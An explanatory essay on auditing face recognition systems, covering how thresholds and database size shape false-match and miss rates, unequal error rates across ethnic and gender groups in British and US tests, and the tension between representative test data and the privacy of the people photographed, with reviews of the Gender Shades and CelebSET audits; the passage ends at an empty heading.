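# Should face recognition audits mirror the people affected? Representative test data and privacy

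## How face recognition is audited

Face recognition software identifies people in photographs or video by comparing their faces with photographs on file. People use it to unlock phones and pass through border gates, and police forces use it to identify suspects. It makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to a mistaken match, most of them of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

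An audit of face recognition measures a system's errors for each group of people, in order to hold its maker or user to account. It can find errors only for the kinds of people whose photographs are in the test data, so auditors are told that the data should reflect the people the system will affect. But that means collecting photographs, many of them of people from small or mistreated groups, who have the most to fear from a face database.

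Engineers distinguish four tasks that outsiders often treat as one. Detection locates faces in an image. Analysis guesses traits such as gender or age, without trying to establish who the person is. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification compares one photograph with many to find which, if any, show the same person. Results for one task do not carry over to another. For example, the influential audit *Gender Shades* (2018) tested software that guesses gender, which is analysis, and did not test whether software could recognise anybody.

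### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Suppose a detective has a still of an unknown man from a shop camera. That still is the probe image, the photograph of the person the system is asked to recognise. The software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings it holds for a reference database, such as a police force's custody photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Developers train the software to give high scores to two pictures of the same person and low scores to pictures of different people, but the score is not the probability of a match, and each developer uses a different scale. The software then returns the highest-scoring photographs as a candidate list.

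In a talk, Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that runs the largest tests of face recognition, showed a list of eight candidates from a search, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator could review all eight, or the operator could set a face-match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first candidate. Without a threshold, the software always returns someone, even when the person in the image is not in the database.

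Live face recognition works the same way, except that the probe images come from a camera pointed at passers-by. The reference database is then called a watchlist, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert.

### Two errors and one threshold

Testers measure identification with two kinds of search. In the first, the person in the probe image is in the database, and the share of these searches that return the right person is the true positive identification rate (TPIR). In the second, the person is not in the database, so any match is wrong, and the share of these searches that return a match is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

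Lowering the threshold can find more of the right people but also report more strangers, as in this invented example. A tester runs ten searches of each kind. In the first ten, the right person scores 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72. In the second ten, the most similar stranger scores 0.83, 0.79 and 0.74 in three searches and below 0.70 in the other seven. At a threshold of 0.85, the system finds six of the right people and reports no strangers, so TPIR is 60% and FPIR is zero. At 0.80, it finds eight of the right people and reports one stranger, so TPIR is 80% and FPIR is 10%. At 0.70, it finds all ten right people and reports three strangers, so TPIR is 100% and FPIR is 30%.

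Real systems show the same pattern at much lower error rates. The figures below come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that searches the country's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not.

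| Threshold | Searches that wrongly return a match (FPIR) | Searches that find the right person (TPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise that as 99.9% accuracy, but the figure does not measure what happens to people who are not in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise TPIR by less than one percentage point and produce twelve times as many false matches.

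The size of the database also affects the FPIR, because each extra photograph could falsely match someone who is not in the database. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a watchlist of 180,000 faces produced an FPIR of 0.17% at a threshold that police have used. The laboratory expects a watchlist a tenth of that size to produce a tenth of the false alerts, or about 1 for every 5,700 people who are not on the list. An FPIR is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its threshold and database size.

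Who a false match harms depends on how the system is used. When police search for an unknown suspect after a crime, a false match harms someone in the reference database, who may become a suspect because of a resemblance. In live use, it first harms the passer-by whom an officer stops, though the person on the watchlist may also be wrongly logged as having been there. The affected population, meaning everyone a deployed system can help or harm, therefore includes both people on file and people who walk past the camera.

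### Why auditors report errors by group

The 2.7% in the middle row of the table is an average across groups with very different error rates. At that threshold, the National Physical Laboratory measured an FPIR of 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. If it had tested only its White volunteers, it would have found almost no false positives. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Black women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by several attributes at once, and reporting results by ethnicity alone would have shown roughly half their actual error rate.

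At a strict threshold of 0.90, the system made no false matches, but its misses were uneven across groups. It found 97.9% of the Asian subjects it should have found, 91.3% of the White subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. Whether a miss is a harm depends on the setting, since it locks an employee out of a building but may spare a suspect an investigation.

A face recognition system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the probe image, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, the same threshold produces more false matches for the first group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives too few faces of a group in the training data as one possible cause, and notes that these gaps in false matches appear even with excellent photographs.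 Missed matches depend more on the photography, for instance on poor lighting of dark skin or a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people.

The size of the gaps is disputed. In 2019 NIST found false positive rates that often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best verification system of March 2025 falsely matched women from West Africa who were older than 65 at 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. It also warns that small groups give noisy estimates, that a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier still, and that wrongly labelled photographs may be more common in some countries than in others. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. This was a personal remark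 without supporting data, so it should carry less weight than tests on more than a billion pairs of photographs, but the extreme ratios also deserve some caution. There is no serious doubt that gaps exist, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that they remained in NIST's results.

An overall accuracy figure can also mislead because it combines false matches and misses. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, describes two groups for whom a system is equally accurate overall but has different rates of each error. In police work, the group with the higher rate of false matches could face more wrongful suspicion despite the equal accuracy.

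### What makes a test an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "audit" for an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. By this definition, measuring error rates is not enough. Auditors may work for the same company as the engineers if the two groups are adequately separate. Auditors with a contract get access to the system more easily. Outsiders choose their own targets, but they often struggle to get access, and companies may retaliate against them.

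On this account, an audit has four stages. Auditors work out whom the system might harm, decide what standard it has to meet, measure how it performs, and take the results to people who can act on them. Most of the argument about representative data concerns the third stage, measurement, where face recognition auditors commonly use a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images for testing and comparing systems. But the choice of faces begins at the first stage, because an auditor who never thought of a group as being at risk will not look for its photographs.

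### The conflict in "Saving Face"

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) write in *Saving Face* that audit benchmarks should reflect the populations the technology will affect, but that collecting a dataset large and varied enough to do so can endanger the privacy of the people in it. The six authors, including the two who wrote *Gender Shades*, had built such benchmarks themselves.

Depending on how auditors store and share test images, other people may get hold of sensitive biometric data and use it for something other than the audit. The people pictured may also not have consented to this use of their images. IBM took the pictures for its *Diversity in Faces* dataset from the photo site Flickr, where the uploaders had released them under open licences, but neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

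The remaining risks fall mainly on the groups that a more representative dataset is supposed to help. Efforts to add more of their faces can become tokenism, which treats people only as examples of their group, or exploitation, in which others profit from their faces and they get nothing. These efforts can also help a hostile government or attacker monitor the group or single it out for violence. Raji and colleagues mention these harms briefly and cite other scholars for the evidence. Their own example is a start-up's deal with the government of Zimbabwe for the faces of millions of citizens, which served to improve a product rather than to audit one.

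Using equal numbers of photographs from each group also makes the burden uneven, because it takes a larger share of the photographs of whichever group has fewer. If a public collection holds 1,000 photographs of White people and 100 of Black people, an auditor who wants 50 of each will use one in twenty of the photographs of White people and half of those of Black people. Raji and colleagues encountered a milder form of this imbalance with CelebSET, the celebrity benchmark they built for their paper.

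They write, however, that nobody should use a benchmark to judge how a system performs on a group the benchmark under-represents. Auditors therefore have to either collect more data or limit their claims. An auditor who decides that collecting more faces would be too dangerous can still publish an honest result, but has to say which groups it does not cover.

When lawmakers proposed making good audit results a condition for approving face recognition, Raji and colleagues objected that an audit can give grounds to stall or halt a deployment but cannot by itself justify one. A high error rate for Black women is a fault whatever else the test left out, but a low one is evidence only about the groups, photographs and task in the test. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one leading system missed about one correct match in 500 with police mugshots, but about one in 30 with pictures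 taken at a kiosk. Even representative data would not remove this limit entirely. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that, in machine learning generally, equal performance across groups can be an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities.

One objection is that this leaves a developer with no way to pass an audit. Raji and colleagues would accept that, because they want the inquiry to start with whether the product has an ethical use at all, which no error rate can settle. The opposite danger is that a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, calls "audit washing".

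### Who is pictured, who agreed and who can look

Arguments about representation and privacy often treat three separate questions as one: whose faces are in the data, whether those people agreed to be included, and who can see the images afterwards. A good answer to one question does not imply a good answer to the others.

In the British police test, the 401 people whose faces served as probe images gave informed consent, which means agreement to a stated use by someone who has been told its risks and can refuse or withdraw. The software compared their images with about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people from the Metropolitan Police's files. Both sets were roughly balanced by ethnicity and gender, but the National Physical Laboratory reports consent only from the volunteers.

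NIST uses government photographs, including pictures from border crossings, so it can test on far more people than any volunteer study. Its research protections office decided that the tests are not human subjects research under federal rules, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020). That decision determines which rules apply to the work, but not whether the travellers agreed to the use of their photographs.

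NIST's tests protect privacy better than public benchmarks do. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on sequestered data, meaning images that it keeps and never gives to the developers or the public. This also makes the test more reliable, because a developer who can download a benchmark can train on it, and a good score then proves very little. However, outsiders cannot examine the photographs and have to take NIST's word for who is in them.

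## What it means to reflect the affected population

Suppose an auditor wants test data that reflect the people a system will affect, and can photograph 401 people in England and Wales. The auditor could include at least one person from every ethnic group. A proportional sample would match each group's share of the population, so about 328 of the 401 people would be White and 16 Black. A balanced sample would have about equal numbers from each group. The auditor could also recruit most heavily from the groups that a mistake would hurt most, or focus less on who is photographed and more on matching the cameras and lighting the police will use. Each of these samples reflects the population in some ordinary sense, but they would require keeping photographs of different people.

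### What "representative" means

In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sets them out with modern examples. The sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. It can cover the population, with every relevant group present in any number. It can be free of selective forces, as in a random draw, or consist of typical specimens. Some writers use the term as a placeholder for a sampling method they describe later, and others use it as praise without giving a reason.

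Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two large machine learning conferences in 2021. The idea of representativeness as coverage appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other. The idea of a dataset as a miniature of the population appeared in only 14% and 31%, respectively. So a dataset that its makers call representative is more likely to offer variety than true proportions.

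*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) reports that the face recognition auditors Buolamwini and Raji, who co-wrote *Saving Face*, coined "user-representative" for datasets with equal numbers from each subgroup of users. In a country where one group is twenty times the size of another, such a dataset would be far from a miniature of the population. The demand in *Saving Face* that benchmarks reflect the affected population may also mean equal numbers, since the celebrity benchmark that Raji and colleagues built for the paper has 20 people from each of four groups.

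No test sample can match the affected population on every trait. One that matches the census on ethnicity may still differ from the population in age, skin tone or how many people wear glasses, so somebody has to decide which traits count. Chasalow and Levy show how that decision can leave people out. *Middletown*, a 1929 study of a city in Indiana, sought a place "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but excluded the answers of Black pupils from a survey of the city's schoolchildren.

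Developers face a trade-off between a miniature and coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict Californians' incomes, using either a miniature of the population or a sample that deliberately over-represented unusual people. The second model's error was about 5% higher overall, but its predictions differed about a third less between White and Native American people. The choice is easier for testers, because the mix of people in a test does not change the software. If the test includes enough people from each group, testers can measure each group separately and combine the results in any proportions.

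### Whose faces, and in which photographs

Before choosing a sample, the auditor has to say which population it should reflect. Chasalow and Levy note that this is rarely the whole nation and more often the people with direct experience of the system. In police use, that population includes the people in the reference database as well as those in the probe images. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the database's make-up can change the error rates for the groups searched against it.

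The test database held about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups, including Black women, whose FPIR was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women account for 1% of arrests among those six groups, so a database of the same size with that mix would hold about 1,800 photographs of Black women. Most of the wrong candidates in the test came from the same group as the person in the probe image. If all of them did, and false matches were proportional to the number of photographs from that group, the FPIR for Black women would fall to roughly 0.6%. The 9.9% therefore applies to Black women searched against 30,000 photographs of other Black women, and it does not carry over unchanged to another database.

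Passers-by are harder to describe, because no census records who walks past a camera. The same police van might be parked outside a football ground on Saturday and in a shopping street on Monday. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. For live face recognition, a claim that a sample is proportional to the people affected is therefore usually a guess. Separate error rates for each group are more useful, because the police can combine them for whatever crowd they expect.

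The photographs also have to resemble those the system will handle. The international standards for biometric testing distinguish a technology evaluation, which runs software on stored images, from a scenario evaluation, which tests a whole system on a test crew in a simulated application. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) treats technology evaluation as an important first phase that should be followed up with testing in real-life situations. Even a perfectly balanced sample, if photographed in a studio, could miss the performance gap that poor lighting causes for people with dark skin.

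ISO/IEC 19795-10, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on performance differences between demographic groups (ISO, 2024), requires testers to report any departure from the conditions of intended use. It also describes a trade-off between tightly controlled tests, which can show more clearly what caused a difference between groups, and field tests, which are closer to what people will experience. Matching the conditions of use, at least, need not require images of more people, because one volunteer can pose for several cameras.

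### How many people each group needs

The worked example below uses group sizes and census shares from the National Physical Laboratory's report on the police software. The arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from the laboratory.

*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommends the rule of three for judging a test without errors. If the software makes a mistake on a fraction *p* of people, the chance that *N* independent trials all go right is (1 − *p*)^*N*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*N*, which the rule uses as the upper limit on the error rate. After 300 independent trials without an error, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is 1% or less.

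Black people make up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales, so a proportional sample of 401 people contains about 16 of them. If the software made no mistakes on these 16, the rule would put the upper limit on its error rate for Black people at about 19%. Software that wrongly matched one Black person in ten would have almost a one-in-five chance of making no errors on these 16.

The laboratory's own test was roughly balanced and included 111 Black people. If it had made no errors on them, the upper limit on their error rate would be 2.7%. A proportional sample would need about 2,775 people to include 111 Black people, and about 2,270 of them would be White. Both designs need the same number of Black people, because that number depends only on how precisely the auditor wants to measure their error rate. Choosing the balanced sample therefore reduces the number of White people photographed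 but not the number of Black people.

The more accurate the software, the more faces a test needs. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 people from each group. Measuring a low rate takes more people than showing that it is below a limit. Mansfield and Wayman also give a rule of 30, under which a test must produce at least 30 errors for the tester to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At the FPIR of 0.04% that the laboratory measured for White people, getting 30 errors would take 75,000 independent searches.

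### Many comparisons from few people

Comparing every photograph with every other produces many comparisons from few people, but those comparisons are not independent. Fifty people with five photographs each yield about 31,000 comparisons. If none produced a false match, applying the rule of three to all 31,000 would put the upper limit on the false match rate at 0.01%. But fifty people can be split into only 25 pairs with no one in more than one, and for 25 trials the limit is 12%. The real uncertainty lies between these figures, since the extra comparisons add some information.

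Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out why. In this example, each person takes part in 1,225 comparisons with photographs of other people. If the software tends to give one woman high scores against strangers, many of her comparisons will go wrong together. For *G* people with equal numbers of photographs, the variance of the measured false match rate is

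2*V* / [*G*(*G* − 1)] + 4(*G* − 2)*C* / [*G*(*G* − 1)]

where *V* is the variance of the error rate from one pair of people to another, and *C* is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. The first term shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people. The second shrinks only in proportion to the number of people, and taking more photographs of the same people cannot remove it.

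In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, confidence intervals that ignored the dependence created by shared people were too narrow and became less reliable as the sample grew. Such intervals could make two equally accurate algorithms look different. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a type of interval that accounts for this dependence, and warn that small intersectional groups are especially prone to the problem. Their study covers only verification and leaves database searches for later work.

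The police test suggests that such searches have a similar problem. It included 60 Black women. If each had the average number of searches for people not in the database, together they would account for about 590. If those searches were independent, the standard error of their 9.9% FPIR would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give.

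Readers often cannot check for this. According to *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), biometric studies usually publish their headline figure without an uncertainty interval, although under the general standard for biometric testing they should report the statistical uncertainty and the numbers of people and comparisons.

### Who bears the burden of being sampled

About 2.4 million residents of England and Wales are Black and 49 million are White. If an auditor draws 111 people at random from each group, a Black resident has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of selection, roughly 20 times a White resident's chance of 1 in 440,000. This seems to support the worry in *Saving Face* that sampling equal numbers places a heavier burden on smaller groups.

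In the proportional sample of 2,775, however, every resident has the same chance of selection, about 1 in 22,000, which is the chance the Black resident had before. The ratio has fallen from 20 to 1 only because the auditor has photographed more than 2,000 additional White people. The number of people exposed, and the harm that exposure could do to each of them, is a better measure of privacy loss than the ratio. Auditors could lower the ratio by collecting thousands of faces they do not need, without making anyone safer.

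The absolute number also shows what is troubling about balancing a sample of fixed size. Changing a sample of 401 from proportional to the mix in the police test raises the number of Black participants from 16 to 111. This exposes 95 more Black people to the audit's privacy risks in return for a much tighter limit on the error rate for their group.

The burden relative to a group's size does matter when the group is very small. A sample of 111 people from a community of 500 would include more than one in five of its members, and a leaked file would be close to a register of the community. The same few people might also face requests from every new audit. Even when the numbers are acceptable, being represented in a dataset gives people no control over its use, as Chasalow and Levy point out.

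### Recovering the population average

Reweighting can still produce an estimate for an unbalanced population from a balanced test. It multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the population and adds up the results. The table applies this method to the laboratory's FPIRs at a threshold of 0.80. The averages are again illustrative. They are based on the assumption that each ethnic group in the census has equal numbers of women and men, and the three groups are scaled up from 95% of residents to 100%.

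| Group | Measured FPIR | Share of residents | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| White men | 0.0% | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| **Average FPIR** | **3.1% (equal weights)** | **0.67%** | **0.55%** |

Changing the weights from equal to census shares lowers the average by about four-fifths, though the software treats every group as before. The reweighted average is the useful one for a police force that wants to know how many false matches its officers will have to handle, but it is close to worthless as evidence of fairness. With census weights, Black women make up 2.1% of the people searched for but 31% of the false positives, which the low average does not show.

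The laboratory did its own reweighting at the looser threshold of 0.70 to see who would appear on the candidate lists. With equal numbers of searches from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. With searches in proportion to arrests, their share fell to 9%, and the share of White men rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

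Reweighting cannot give an error rate for a group the test left out. The table omits the 5% of residents who are not Asian, Black or White. If their FPIR were 10%, the average for the whole population would be about 1.1% instead of 0.67%. Reweighting also cannot correct for test photographs that are better than those in real use, or for a test database with a different mix of people, because either would change the error rates within each group.

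Error rates can differ within a group too. In the police test, the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Weights based only on ethnicity and sex will give the wrong error rate for a population that is older or younger than the volunteers. Volunteers may also differ from that population in ways nobody recorded. Mansfield and Wayman warn that people with unusual features, regular jobs or physical disabilities may be under-represented, and that those who object most strongly to the technology are unlikely to volunteer.

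Reweighting magnifies any uncertainty about the largest group. The test found no false positives among its 86 White men. If each man is cautiously counted as a single trial, then by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Since White men account for 69% of arrests, that alone could add 2.4 percentage points to the reweighted average of 0.55%.

### The best mix depends on the question

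A known formula gives the best mix of groups for estimating a precise average across the whole population. Chasalow and Levy credit a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman with helping to establish stratified sampling, in which the sampler draws separately from each group. People can have different chances of selection, as long as the sampler knows those chances and can use them to weight the results. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample, so a representative method can produce a sample that is out of proportion to the population.

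Neyman allocation makes each group's sample size proportional to its share of the population times the standard deviation within the group. For an error rate *p*, with one search per person, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A larger group gets a larger sample because it counts for more in the average. So does a group with an error rate closer to 50%, because its results vary more than those of a group for which the software is almost always right.

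If the only goal is an accurate national average, the best sample of 401 people would have about 167 Asian, 84 Black and 150 White people, given census shares and the FPIRs for the three ethnic groups (4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people). That is five times as many Black people as in a proportional sample. But the calculation depends on error rates that the test has not yet measured. If the true rate for White people were 0.2%, the best number of Black people would drop from 84 to 57.

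The best statistical argument for a balanced sample applies when an auditor cares about inequality and so wants to compare groups. The population shares then drop out of the formula. To measure the gap between two groups as precisely as possible, the auditor should sample each in proportion to its standard deviation alone, which means equal numbers if their error rates are similar.

The formula can also weight false matches by harm. If a false match of a Black person counted three times as much as any other, the best sample of 401 for estimating total harm would include about 177 Black people. The factor of three is arbitrary, and choosing a real one would require a judgement about policing that can't be drawn from a face recognition test. Raji and colleagues accept that a focus on skin type may make sense for systems that police might use, because people of colour are over-policed. They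 add that this focus can miss others, such as the transgender Uber drivers whom facial analysis software locked out of their accounts. Weighting by harm also worsens the conflict with privacy, because it requires more faces from the groups most at risk.

### How intersectional groups multiply

These numbers grow quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Three ethnic groups and two sexes make six groups, and adding the police test's four age bands would make 24. Its 401 people would then average 17 to a group, which is only enough to rule out error rates above about 18%. Putting 111 people in every group would take 2,664. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided their census data by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which makes 54 groups, and stopped there to avoid groups that were too small. At 111 people each, those groups would need almost 6,000 people. Ruling out error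 rates above 1% in every group would take 16,200.

Proportional samples become impractical much sooner. If a quarter of Black women fall into a given age band, Black women in that band make up about 0.5% of residents, and a proportional sample would need about 22,000 people to include 111 of them.

Testers need less data if they test each attribute separately and assume that the effects add up. That assumption is risky. In the police results, women had a higher FPIR than men overall (3.8% against 1.5%), but among Asian people the men had the higher measured rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Testers can also treat age or skin lightness as a continuous scale, which ISO/IEC 19795-10 allows. They can then use every participant to estimate how errors change along the scale, but a smooth curve can miss a problem confined to one small group.

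The standard sets no limit on the gap between groups, but it requires testers to write down in advance which groups they will compare, what size of difference interests them, and how many people they need and why. So auditors at least have to justify the number of faces before collecting them. ISO also advises against guessing people's group from their photographs, because whatever distorts the image could then affect both the guess and the match. Auditors who collect new data therefore usually have to ask participants for their ethnicity, age and sex and store the answers with the photographs, which makes the file more useful to anyone who wants to single out a group.

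## Audits that reuse existing photographs

The quickest way to get faces for an audit is to reuse photographs that someone else has collected. These often come with a name, sex and date of birth, so the auditor does not need to recruit or question volunteers. The audits that first drew wide attention to unequal error rates used photographs from parliaments, film databases, sports websites, police forces and border agencies. The auditors did not ask the people pictured whether they wanted to take part.

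### Legislators from six countries

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, responded to a shortage of darker-skinned faces in existing benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, and 86.2% of Adience, a set of Flickr photographs for testing software that guesses age and gender. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, so software could get every one of them wrong and still score above 92% on either benchmark.

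Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 legislators in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, and combined African with Nordic countries to get a wide range of skin tones. They graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and counted the three lightest types as lighter. By that measure, 53.6% were lighter-skinned and 46.4% darker-skinned, and about 270 were darker-skinned women.

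*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face is male or female. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on newer versions and on software from two more companies. The table shows how often each company's software guessed wrong.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
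|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and each cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by more than 17 percentage points. The two companies added in the second audit did worse than all three. This suggests that publishing a company's name along with its error rates leads companies to reduce those errors. But the audits covered only five companies, the three named first were not chosen at random, and those three knew which test they had failed.

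The benchmark also became less informative as the software got better. IBM's 34.7% error rate represents errors on about 94 women, with a standard error of around three percentage points. Microsoft's 1.5% represents errors on about four women, so one or two lucky guesses would change the rate a lot.

Legislators are a convenient group to test, but they don't represent the wider public well. They are all adults, few are very young, and they sit for posed portraits in decent light. None of the benchmark's six countries is in Asia or the Americas. The benchmark could show that software failed on dark-skinned women even in good photographs, but not how it would perform on a teenager in Manila or a blurred face in a shop.

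### Eighty celebrities

Raji and colleagues built CelebSET as a benchmark that would cover more tasks than guessing gender. They took photographs from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and picked the 20 most photographed people in each of four groups: darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. They chose ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each person, for a total of 1,600 images.

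An October 2019 audit tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks. The figures below are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each system handled best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
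| Spotting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in guessing gender, and their gaps on that task had almost disappeared. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points, or one photograph out of 400. Clarifai, which no audit had tested before, had a gap of 19 points. But Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, so Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested in public.

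I would put more weight on the gender row than on the contrast between gender and age.

Guessing an age to within eight years is a harder task, which leaves more room for a gap. Even Microsoft's software was only 74% accurate overall. A small gap can also come from poor software. Clarifai's gap in spotting smiles was only three points, but half the photographs showed a smile and its accuracy was 56%, so it did little better than chance for everyone.

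The three systems most often did worst on darker-skinned women. However, all three detected smiles least accurately on lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft's had the most trouble finding the faces of darker-skinned men.

Naming the celebrity is the only one of the five tasks that involves recognising someone. The three systems named the celebrity correctly in 87% to 99% of the photographs, which is comparable to a TPIR. Raji and colleagues did not measure how often the software gave a celebrity's name to a stranger, the kind of error that leads to wrongful arrests.

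The researchers checked whose names the systems could return. Among the celebrities whose ethnicity they could trace, White people made up 75% of Clarifai's list and 37% of their estimate of Microsoft's. Clarifai's list had no one labelled Hispanic, and Microsoft's had 10 people out of 41,678. A test on 80 famous faces would have missed these disparities, which are in the reference database rather than the probe images.

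### What balancing left unbalanced

CelebSET has equal numbers of men and women and of darker- and lighter-skinned people, but the groups differ in average age. The lighter-skinned women average 32 years old, the darker-skinned women 37, the lighter-skinned men 39 and the darker-skinned men 41. Raji and colleagues warn that a gap between two of these groups might therefore come from age instead of skin tone or sex. Age differences could explain part of the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned women in Microsoft's age guesses. They are a weaker explanation for Amazon's gap, which was between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, because those groups' average ages are only two years apart.

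The group labels are rough too. Raji and colleagues took "Black" and "White" from celebrity fan websites and then checked skin type by eye, so the benchmark excludes anyone those sites labelled differently. Twenty people per group is also very few. By the rule of three, software that made no mistakes on 20 independent people could still have an error rate of up to 15%, and more photographs of the same 20 celebrities do little to lower that limit.

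The paper also reports how balancing affected privacy, but its figures do not agree. It states that a photograph of a Black person in the source collection was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET as one of a White person. However, its breakdown of IMDB-WIKI lists 29,613 photographs of Black people and 338,896 of White people, and CelebSET uses 800 from each group. If the photographs came from that pool, the chances were about 1 in 37 for a photograph of a Black person and 1 in 424 for one of a White person, a ratio of about 11 to 1. A ratio of two would require a narrower pool, such as photographs of only the most famous people, and the paper does not describe one.

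On that breakdown, an auditor who wanted 30,000 photographs of each group could not get them from IMDB-WIKI at all.

None of the 80 celebrities agreed to be in a face recognition benchmark. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had no practical way to contact the celebrities. An opt-out would do little for people who never learned they were in the data, and removing anyone would change the benchmark, so later results could not be compared with earlier ones. The extra exposure was probably small for people whose photographs were already widely published. Their fame also makes them poor stand-ins for the public, because developers may well have trained their software on pictures of them.

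Publishing results also made later audits harder. IBM withdrew face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing*. Raji and colleagues think developers should lose access to a flawed product, but point out that paying customers may keep using software that outsiders can no longer afford to test.

Some critics question whether software that guesses gender should be made more accurate. Software that sorts every face into male or female excludes non-binary people even when its error rates are equal across groups, and an audit that rewards companies for improving it can make the task seem acceptable.

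### The benchmarks researchers still use

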